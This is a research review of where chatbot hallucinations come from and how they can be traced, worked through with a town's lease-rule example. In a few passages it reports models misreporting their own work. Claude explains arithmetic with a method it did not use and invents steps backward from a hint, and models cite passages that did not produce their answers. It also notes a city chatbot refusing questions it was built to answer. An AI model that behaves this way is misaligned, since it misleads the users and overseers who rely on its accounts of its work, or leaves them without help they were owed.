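Berdoz and colleagues tried their method on small models of the same design as GPT-2. In the factual test, BM25 was better at finding the single most influential passage, but their method did better on every longer list of passages. TrackStar barely beat a random choice, though it had done much better in Chang and colleagues' test. Berdoz and colleagues had left out one of TrackStar's corrections and used much smaller models, so it's hard to tell which result is typical. They checked their own method by removing documents and retraining the model, but only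 for four generated texts, all from a model trained on novels and other literary works.

Using only the size of the difference also discards its sign. In the lease example, the outdated leaflet pushes the answer toward 30 days and the new ordinance pushes it away. Both could appear at the top of the list, so a clerk would have to read them to know which to remove.

### Models designed for tracing

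All these methods are meant to recover a connection between an answer and its training documents that ordinary training doesn't record. A developer could instead build a model that keeps this connection visible, as Ley and colleagues, from Harvard and the company Guide Labs, did with a design called PRISM.

PRISM changes the last stage of the model. Just before predicting a token, an ordinary model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, z. PRISM rebuilds z from a small selection of learned patterns called prototypes, p₁, p₂ and so on, plus a remainder r. Training keeps each prototype close to a cluster of real passages from the training data. The score of every possible next token then splits into separate contributions:

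scores = W r + a₁ W p₁ + a₂ W p₂ + …

W is the table that converts internal numbers into token scores, and each a measures how strongly a prototype is active. If one prototype contributed most of the score for "30", a researcher could look up the training passages around that prototype.

The models had between 130 million and 1.6 billion weights. In general tests, they matched ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points on average. Tracing was about 500 times faster than with gradient methods that used the same amount of memory. The test results are good evidence that models, at least of this size, can be made traceable with little loss of accuracy.

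PRISM identifies a group of similar passages, which may not include the document that introduced an error. The remainder r has no passages attached, so an answer that depends mainly on r stays unexplained. The earlier stages, which determine z, are the same as in any other model. An operator can't add PRISM to a chatbot it already rents, because the cleanest prototypes came from training the whole model with them from the start.

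Liu and colleagues also mention a 2024 approach by Khalifa and others that trains a model to cite documents from its own pre-training data. These citations would need the same checks as the links that chatbots display now.

### Errors with no document behind them

Even a perfect tracing method would find a false document only if one existed. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training text for false statements that language models had made and sorted the errors into three kinds. In the first, the training text contained the false statement, or a true statement that was misleading out of context. In the second, the text contained the correct fact, but the model recalled it incorrectly. In the third, the text contained neither, and the model had invented the answer.

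How wrong answers related to the text that the researchers searched depended heavily on the task. When models wrote programs, they sometimes loaded software packages that do not exist, and between 38% and 72% of these package names appeared somewhere in the text. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the text commonly included the correct one. When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

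These figures are rough. Of the models in the package test, only OLMo had public training data, so for the others the researchers searched collections that the developers might have used. The counts were also small, and OLMo's 38% is 28 of 73 names. Training data can contain both the true and the false version of a fact, so one error can belong to two kinds. Finding a false statement in the training text does not prove that it caused the error, and Ravichander and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

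A wrong answer can be traced to a document only if the error appears in the training text, and even then the document may be accurate. Some of the package names referred to a programmer's private files, and others to packages that had since been withdrawn, so the programs that mentioned them may have worked. The old leaflet about leases was correct when the town printed it, and a page from the next town may be correct today. Deleting such pages from the training data would remove true information along with the cause of the error.

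An error of recall needs a different fix, because the ordinance with the 60-day rule is already in the training data. Adding more copies of it might help, but there is no false document to delete. When a model makes up an answer entirely, there is neither a false document to delete nor a correct one to reinforce. ChatGPT may well have made up its wrong birthday for Max Schrems.

Chang and colleagues worked backward from wrong answers, using TrackStar to trace the 1,592 answers from their model that were scored as wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the ten most influential passages supported the model's answer, but many of these answers were in fact right. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key said comedian, and he is both. More often, the influential passages matched only part of the question, such as a surname, which suggests that the model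 had guessed. An operator who traced a batch of ordinary factual errors this way would probably find a false document behind only a minority of them.

### Who could trace a deployed chatbot

Most commercial developers do not release their training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested how well an outsider can trace an answer to its training documents without the model's weights. An outsider who knows the general type of model can get useful estimates from a smaller model of the same type trained on the same data. The estimates fail if the type is unknown, even when the outsider can send questions to the original model.

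In all of these tests, the outsider had the complete training data. Zhang and colleagues explain that the task is largely impossible without it, because there are no documents to rank. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A town might learn from a summary that the developer collected pages from government websites, but not whether the old leaflet was among them.

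The developer has the weights and may have kept the training documents. If so, it could build an index like the one for OLMo and search it whenever someone reports an error. If the answer repeats a distinctive false phrase, the search could identify a likely source within seconds. Confirming that the document caused the answer would still require retraining, perhaps with a smaller model.

Many answers may not trace back to a short list of training documents. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training sequences, so typical outputs did not come from memorising a handful of them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution gets worse when several documents contain the same information.

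## Theory and measurement: why the model answers confidently when it is wrong

When a model makes up a birthday, there may be no false document to trace the error to. Statistical theory partly explains the error. A model that imitates sentences about birthdays well will produce dates even for people whose birthdays were never in its training data.

### A minimum error rate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turned this idea into a lower bound on errors. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. A model can learn from examples to tell which of two numbers is larger, but it can't work out Max Schrems's birthday from other people's birthdays.

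To apply the bound, you need to know how much is missing from the training data. Suppose the data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If you removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining data no longer gave that person's birthday. A new question about a birthday, drawn in the same way as the statements, has about the same chance of concerning someone the data doesn't cover. This method, called the Good–Turing estimate, goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the facts that appear once to estimate how much is missing, though the model may well get those facts right.

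Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, their bound for arbitrary facts is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and W is the number of possible wrong answers. For birthdays, W is 364. In the example, s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, minus δ. With only 1 million statements and the same s, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls below 8%. The bound is nearly tight for large N, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure with an error rate of about 20%.

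The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires a weaker property, which is that the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/W make up the same share of the model's output as of real text. The term δ is the difference between these two shares. If the shares differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss, so pre-training tends to push δ toward zero. OpenAI's measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after the later stages of training.

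The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help answer another. Real training text contains errors, which would normally make a model do worse than the bound. The 2023 version also had to assume that no missing fact is far more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training data until the bound is uninformative.

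The newer bound gives no useful information about the lease example either. If the only plausible notice periods are 30, 60 and 90 days, there are two wrong answers, so 2/W equals 1 and the minimum error rate is below zero. The old 30-day rule may also be in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues treat false training text as a separate cause of error. The theory doesn't explain invented court cases well either. Kalai and Vempala argue that references to publications usually appear several times in the training data, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The same should hold for most published court decisions. A model may still fail to store them all, but because of its own limits rather than the training data.

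### How abstention and retrieval escape the bound

Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound does not apply to this program because it is badly calibrated, meaning that "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in ordinary text. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have only been pre-trained, and developers can then train a model to abstain.

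A model that abstains when unsure may withhold correct answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a related trade-off, citing *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. Missing some valid answers may be acceptable for a town's chatbot if it avoids false ones, but New York's MyCity chatbot refused even questions it was supposed to cover.

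Retrieval offers another alternative to guessing or abstaining because it puts the missing fact into the model's input. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since checking the answer against the document could catch the mistake. But if the search finds nothing useful, the model must again guess or abstain, and Kalai and colleagues argue that its later training favours guessing.

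### Why tests reward guessing

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers blame such guesses on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

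"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Right-or-wrong grading | Penalty of 1 point (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 points (t = 0.9) |
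|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | +0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 70% | +0.70 | +0.40 | −2.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

If a test grades answers only as right or wrong, guessing a person's birthday at random scores higher on average than saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests. Nine graded answers this way and gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

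The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both schemes and compare the results. Three of the four work at OpenAI, and the group places much of the responsibility on tests that the whole industry uses. A developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training however the public rankings score them.

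How well penalties work also depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model in the lease example gives "30" a probability of 70%. If it treated that as its chance of being right, it would still answer "30 days" under the one-point penalty and abstain only under the nine-point one. A model that had seen the old rule on hundreds of pages might give "30" a probability of 99%, and it would then answer "30 days" under both penalties.

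### Abstaining when the right authority is missing

In October 2026, Demir tested whether models abstain when none of the legal authorities they are given is the right one. He used the 5,314 test questions from CaseHOLD, a larger set of multiple-choice questions made from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites a case but leaves out the description of what that case decided (its holding). The model has to pick the missing holding from five real ones. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 questions he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

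He compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", a recent type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows three of each.

| Model | Type | Correct overall | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 78.4% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 56.5% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
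| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 50.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | Decision model | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 73.6% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 73.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |

In a court filing, each wrong pick would be a real case cited for something it did not decide, like the citation to *Blackwell v. Eskin*. All six language models made this mistake on more than a third of the questions without a correct holding. Jev made it least often, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions that had a correct answer.

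The two models in the last two rows are almost equally accurate, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding much more often than d1-ultra when the right response was to abstain. Right-or-wrong grading hides this difference. A lawyer would probably prefer d1-ultra, because after an unnecessary abstention the lawyer only has to look something up.

A second model can catch some of these errors. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But the share of questions that a person had to review even though the correct holding was among the options rose from 3.0% with Gemini alone to 12.7%.

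The rates probably overstate the problem for the best current systems. Demir ran the language models with little reasoning, included none of their developers' flagship models, and asked for the holding without encouraging caution. He also studied only one kind of absence. An overruled case may be harder to recognise, because its text still supports the claim.

### What researchers see inside a model

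Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the internal steps that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, by drawing attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a question to the next token of the reply. The researchers built each one in four stages:

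1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, the small units that do much of its computation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The substitute has 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at once, and researchers can label many of them by reading the texts that activate them.
2. They ran the substitute on one question. They copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and added a correction wherever the substitute's numbers differed from the original's.
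3. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered other features and the next token. They then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.
4. They turned groups of features up or down in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The last stage matters because the graph describes the substitute, which only approximates parts of the real model, as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

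They then asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the chat format, the model completed the sentence with a guess, "pickleball", as the theory predicts for a base model. In the chat format, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. The graph traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress it, and the model answers "basketball".

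To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question. The model stopped apologising and named a sport, which in some runs was chess. Activating the features had switched off the step that normally prevents guessing, so the model gave a false answer even though the researchers had added no false information.

The model can make the same mistake without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined without intervention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts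 of a large language model* (2025) calls this kind of error a "misfire", in which the name is familiar enough to suppress the default refusal but the model lacks the fact.

This could also explain some legal errors. When someone asks about ending a lease in a large city, the familiar topic and place might suppress the "can't answer" features even if the model has learned little about that city's rule. This is speculation, since the experiments on false answers dealt with athletes and researchers.

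The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. To get clear effects, the researchers had to change the features by much more than they naturally vary. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

The method has larger limitations too. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they published the successes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model used one part of the question and not another. Nobody can interpret the corrections added in the second stage. A researcher needs hours to understand the result for a question of even a few dozen words, while a chatbot that retrieves documents may work from thousands. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*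 (2025) describes software that now lets outsiders draw such graphs for popular models with public weights, but a town that rents its model over the internet can't draw them for that model.

### Signals that predict a false answer

Detecting a likely error is easier than explaining it. Researchers can record a model's activations during many answers, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

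Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) built such a classifier for each of six models, using fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons. They trained the classifiers on general trivia questions and then tested them on other subjects. As a baseline, they also trained classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Questions | Selected neurons: correct predictions | Random neurons: correct predictions |
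|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| Biomedicine | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Things that do not exist | 43–97% | 51–81% |

The signal was only modestly weaker in biomedicine. Results for invented things, such as a medicine with a made-up name, varied much more. Gao and colleagues write that the selected neurons beat the random ones in every test, but on these questions they report 43% for the selected neurons and 51% for the random ones in one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

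A detector with an accuracy of around 75% would be of limited use to an operator. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the detector correctly classifies 75% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. It would flag 75 wrong answers and 225 right ones, so three out of four warnings would be false alarms.

Other studies disagree about how well such signals carry over. *HACK* (2025) reports a difference of less than 5% when researchers trained a detector with one style of prompt and used it with another, which is an easier test than a change of subject. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), both simple and elaborate detectors performed close to chance outside their training data, even on question-answering tasks with a similar structure. The detectors, models and tasks all differ from those in *H-Neurons*,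 so either result could be right for its own conditions. An operator would need to test a detector on housing questions with known answers before using it for housing law.

The probability that a model gives to its own answer is a much simpler signal than a probe, and it may work as well. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in seven small models, with up to 7 billion weights, on 500 trivia questions. It measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where chance is 50%. In the largest model, the probe scored 67% and the model's own probability scored 75%. The probability also did better in the other four models with at least 410 million weights. The probe's advantage is that it can work before the model has produced any of the answer, although the evidence that its signal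 is strongest at that point was weak.

Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They calculated the direction in which the activations differed between right and wrong answers, then pushed the activations along it, with six strengths and signs. No wrong answer became right in any of the seven models. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader intervention might do better. But if a model has not learned a fact, pushing it toward the state in which it usually answers correctly would not supply the fact. The test also counted "I don't know" as a failure, so it doesn't show whether the push could have made a model abstain.

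When the model was asked to name a paper by Karpathy, suppressing its "known answer" features made it decline to answer rather than name a paper he did write. When Gao and colleagues turned down the neurons they had selected, the models generally became less likely to accept false premises, to give in when a user wrongly disputed a correct answer, or to follow harmful instructions. These neurons seem to influence a general tendency to go along with the user. Turning them down might reduce several kinds of wrong answer, but it would change the chatbot's behaviour on every subject and still wouldn't replace an incorrect "30 days" with "60 days". Knowledge editing aims to find where a model stores a particular fact and change it.

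### Asking the model where it learned something

If an official asked the chatbot where it got the 30-day rule, the reply would be weak evidence of the source, even if it sounded convincing and named a plausible leaflet.

Anthropic found a clear mismatch between how a model reaches an answer and how it explains that answer. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic. When given a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to invent the intermediate steps.

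The model's account of where it learned a fact is probably even less reliable. Training keeps no record of which document changed which weights, as OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners. When someone asks for a source, the model generates a likely reply, just as it generated the notice period. It may name the right source for a famous quotation because many texts print the two together, but it could have learned the words from any of those texts. If the chatbot uses retrieval, the model can also copy a document's name from its input, but the log of what the search fetched is better evidence.

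An attribution graph is more trustworthy than the model's own account because researchers can test it by intervening in the model. For the lease error, a graph might show that features for tenancy and notice periods raised the probability of "30" while features for the town had almost no effect. The developer would learn that the model had applied a general rule and ignored the local one. But the graph's nodes are features, tokens and corrections, not documents. The tenancy features could have formed from thousands of accurate leases, statutes and advice pages. To find out which of these mattered, the developer would still need the training data and a method of training data attribution.

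## Experiments on retrieval: what supplying the right document fixes

Retrieval makes part of this search unnecessary. A clerk investigating the lease error may have ten logged passages to read instead of billions of training documents. If one of them is the old leaflet, the clerk can replace it with the new ordinance without retraining the model, ask the question again the same afternoon, and restore the leaflet if something goes wrong.

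Models usually follow a correct document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, first without a document and then with one. When a model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, the model switched to the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time. It kept its own answer only 4% to 7% of the time, and otherwise gave an answer that matched neither. This is a good result for a repair that takes minutes, but the researchers gave each model the right document, which a deployed chatbot has to find first.

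### From the page to the answer

The lease question passes through five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. **Indexing.** Software copies the town's pages and cuts them into chunks. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, used chunks of 600 tokens, each repeating the last 120 tokens of the one before. If the software last copied the pages before the council voted, or can't read the scanned ordinance, the new rule is missing.
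2. **Search.** The system scores every chunk against the question. It can count shared words, as BM25 does, or use a dense retriever, a model that turns the question and each chunk into lists of numbers and compares them. A tenant asks about "moving out", but the ordinance may speak of "termination of tenancy". The old leaflet, written for tenants, could match better.
3. **Ranking.** The system keeps the best few chunks, often ten. The old and new ordinances may differ in a single number, so they get almost the same score. Neither search method considers dates unless someone adds a rule for them, and the outdated version can come first.
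4. **Prompt.** The system puts the chosen chunks into the model's input. An overlap of 120 tokens ensures that any passage of up to that length appears whole in at least one chunk. If the ordinance sets 60 days and, 300 tokens later, allows 30 days for furnished rooms, the rule and its exception may end up in different chunks, and the search may return only one of them.
5. **Answer.** The model generates a reply from the question, the chunks and its weights. It may misread the passage and apply the exception to everyone. It may also output the "30" that its weights favour, although the passage gives 60.

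A log covers the first four steps, but a clerk must know the rule to notice a missing page. For the fifth step, the log shows only that the right text was there.

### Eight systems and two bodies of law

The same three researchers measured how often such systems hallucinate in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026). They combined two search methods, BM25 and a dense retriever called E5, with four models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and Mixtral 8x7B. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 had written the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert had checked them. A program then split each answer into single claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved chunk supported it.

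The share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 8% (GPT-5 with BM25, on the civil code) to 48% (Llama with E5, on the GDPR). These answers most often contained only one such claim. The table shows the GDPR results for two of the models and combines figures from both papers.

| System | Reference claims that the search found | Claims that match the reference answer | Other claims that a retrieved chunk supports | Claims with no support | Answers with an unsupported claim |
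|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 86% | 50% | 49% | 1.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 65% | 60% | 35% | 5.6% | 36% |
| Llama with BM25 | 83% | 45% | 51% | 4.6% | 30% |
| Llama with E5 | 66% | 48% | 43% | 9.5% | 48% |

The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of search, because they use the same model and questions. When the search found less of what the answer needed, GPT-5 filled the gaps from its weights. Correct claims that no chunk supported rose from 1.6% to 8.6%, and unsupported claims rose from 1.5% to 5.6%. Filling gaps helped more often than it hurt, but the GDPR is a famous law whose text has been stable for years. For a rule that changed last month, the weights would supply the old version.

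The fourth column is harder to interpret because it includes only claims that a retrieved chunk supports. Das and colleagues call these claims incorrect and conclude that models tend to misinterpret relevant passages or generalise too far from them. But many of the claims may be true details that the reference answer left out, especially for GPT-5 with BM25, whose GDPR answers contained 18 claims on average. Others may be true of a different situation, like the 30 days for furnished rooms. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of claim.

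The definition of hallucination also excludes errors that come from outdated pages, so the rates of 8% to 48% leave them out. This kind of error matters most in the lease example. If the search had returned the old leaflet, a retrieved chunk would have supported "30 days", and the program would not have counted it as a hallucination.

Two of the study's other findings need caution. It reports that BM25 consistently found more of the relevant law than E5. This holds for the GDPR, but on the civil code BM25 scored about 65% in the runs with Llama and Mixtral and about 91% in the runs with GPT-4 and GPT-5. The search happens before the model writes anything, so something other than the model must have differed between the runs. The study also gives separate rates for claims that contradict the evidence, and some of these are higher than the rates for all hallucinations. The checking program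 is a likely cause. In a test on GDPR claims that the expert had labelled, it found one of seven contradictions, and only about one in 38 of its contradiction warnings was right.

Das and colleagues repeated the test with 142 questions that another legal expert had written by hand. They report similar trends, and Llama remained among the weakest models. But the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 8% to 34% for GPT-5 with BM25, the best system on the first set of civil code questions. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rates on the new questions, 4% on the GDPR and 8% on the civil code. A town that chose a system based on the first results might have picked the wrong one.

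Questions with a false premise were often harder. All six systems in the second test hallucinated more on these than on general research questions about the GDPR, and four of the six did so on the civil code. One question from the original set asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. Retrieval is poorly suited to such a question because laws rarely list the duties they don't impose, so there is usually no passage to retrieve that would correct the user.

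### When the document and the weights disagree

The other half of *ClashEval* tested what happens when the document is wrong. Wu and colleagues changed the answer in each document, by a little or a lot. On questions the models had answered correctly without a document, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

Whether a model followed the document depended partly on how far the document departed from the model's own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, although the reference gave 30. It answered 30 with the correct document and 45 with one altered to 45. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300, it answered 20 again. Models also followed the document less often when they had given their original answer a high probability.

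This resistance protects users from absurd pages, but it can also obstruct a correct update. If a model was trained on an old legal rule, a document stating the new rule is much like a tampered one, since both contradict what the model learned. The model would probably follow a document that made a modest change, such as from 30 to 60 days. It might not follow one that cut the period to one day, particularly if "30 days" appeared on hundreds of pages in its training data.

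In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a newer version of this experiment on six models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. When a model's answer contained a number that was also in the retrieved passages, usually a year, they replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on its weights.

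For changes of 18 to 40 years, the share of answers from the weights was 1.2% in the smallest model, 13.3% in the largest and 15.7% in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In one model tested at several distances, the share was 4.6% for changes of 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for changes of more than a century, which agrees with the pattern in *ClashEval*. This model gave the original number despite the changed passage 13.2% of the time when it could produce that number without any passage, compared with 2.9% when it could not.

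The researchers in this study at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a page headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the model the old year. Fixing this mistake roughly halved the measured rates. A clerk correcting a housing page would make the same mistake by updating the text but leaving "30-day notice" in the title.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, gave the number in the passage, added the number it had learned in training, and noted that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. Such a response is ideal when the page has been tampered with. If the page contained a new ordinance, the response would tell the tenant that the correct rule looks like a mistake, but it would also alert the operator to a conflict they would not otherwise see.

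Both studies suggest that more capable models follow documents less automatically. But the models they tested are now at least two years old, so neither study shows whether this holds for today's leading systems. Part of Abbas and colleagues' analysis also requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Testing whether the model used the page it cites

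A citation is good evidence of an answer's source only if the cited page influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation faithful and derive two tests from this idea. If someone alters the relevant facts in the cited page, the answer should change or the model should use other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere, the citation should not change.

The planted-word experiments described earlier apply the second test. Wallat and colleagues' figure of up to 57% came from relevant documents that the model had not cited. The rate was 12% for random documents and 55% for documents that the model had cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan found a flaw in the last measure. The model already cited those documents before the words were planted, so a citation afterwards proves little. In their own version, the model cited the documents 79% to 90% of the time with the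 planted words and 100% of the time without them.

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared their model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. The agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model did, and one followed them slightly more often. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more.

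Removing passages is another way to test their influence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the input and record how the probability p of the original answer changes. They then fit the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … 

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays in the input and 0 if it is gone. The weight wᵢ measures how much that sentence contributed to the answer. The fitting method pushes most of these weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

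Suppose the chatbot now answers "60 days" with 95% probability, but with only 25% probability when the ordinance is removed. The left side of the equation drops from 2.9 to −1.1, so the ordinance gets a weight of about 4. A passage about parking permits would get a weight near zero.

This method could distinguish the two failures in the last step of the pipeline. If the chatbot answers "30 days" although the ordinance is in its input, the clerk can remove the ordinance and ask again. If "30" becomes much less likely, the model had probably misread the exception for furnished rooms. If nothing changes, the number more likely comes from the weights. Checking for supporting text would be less informative, since it might find no support in either case.

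The results are less clear when the weights and the page favour the same answer. Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to sort answers by whether they came from the passages or the weights, and it did no better than chance (0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They suggest that removing a passage, as ContextCite does, reduces support for every possible answer at once, while altering it forces a choice between two. Altering is also simpler for a clerk, who can change 60 to 65 in a test copy of the site and see whether the chatbot's answer changes to match. The new number should be plausible, because models are less likely to adopt implausible ones.

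The same study shows that a citation is weak evidence that an answer came from the cited passage. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89% to 100% of the answers that came from the weights carried a citation. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so these citations pointed to text that gave a different one. A standard program for checking whether a passage supports an answer still did no better than chance at picking out these answers.

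Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a model answering from its weights and picking a citation that agrees with the answer. That can happen in ordinary use, where the page and the weights often agree, but it doesn't explain their result, because the text cited in the experiment contradicted the answer. The checking programs they tried were probably just bad at noticing a changed number.

The best signal they found compares the probability of the number with and without the passages, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. *How Do LLMs Cite?* uses a method that requires access to the model's weights. It replaces activations to find the components that drive citation, and reports that changing those components can restore missing citations.

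### Can another model catch the unsupported claims?

Better checkers exist. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of a court opinion and a short claim about it, and asked whether the opinion supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The 3,396 claims came from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote accurate claims in the style of real legal briefs and then altered them, for example by reversing the outcome, attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or adding a precedent that the opinion never mentions.

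Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. The models wrongly accepted only 4.3% of the claims that contradicted the opinion, but 15.4% of the claims that the opinion did not address. This last rate ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 49% for Llama 3.3, though Gemini may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to build the test. Added precedents were the hardest to catch, with an average accuracy of 72%.

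At the average rates, a checker would be useful. If 100 of 1,000 claims had no basis in their source, it would flag about 85 of them, along with about 20 sound ones. In the earlier example with the same numbers, the detector based on a model's neurons produced 225 false alarms. Comparing a claim with a text is evidently easier than judging from a model's internals whether an answer is true. But real errors may be subtler than these, and a deployed system would have to supply the right opinion.

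The supplied text and the model's training can conflict here too. One claim described a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The opinion cited only the section number of the traffic law, but models frequently marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz treat this as a failure because the models used legal knowledge from training instead of the opinion. A practising lawyer might call the claim a fair paraphrase, because the section covers that offence. Relying on training in this way would be harmful if the legislature had since amended the section.

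Given the old leaflet, a checker of this kind would also correctly report that the text supports "30 days".

### What a new page repairs

| What went wrong | Does adding the correct page fix it? | What else may be needed |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked the new rule | Usually | Updating the index and removing old copies, including old numbers in titles |
| The search returned other pages | Not by itself | Wording closer to tenants' questions, or a different search method |
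| The exception was in another chunk | No | Larger chunks, or a page that states the rule and exception together |
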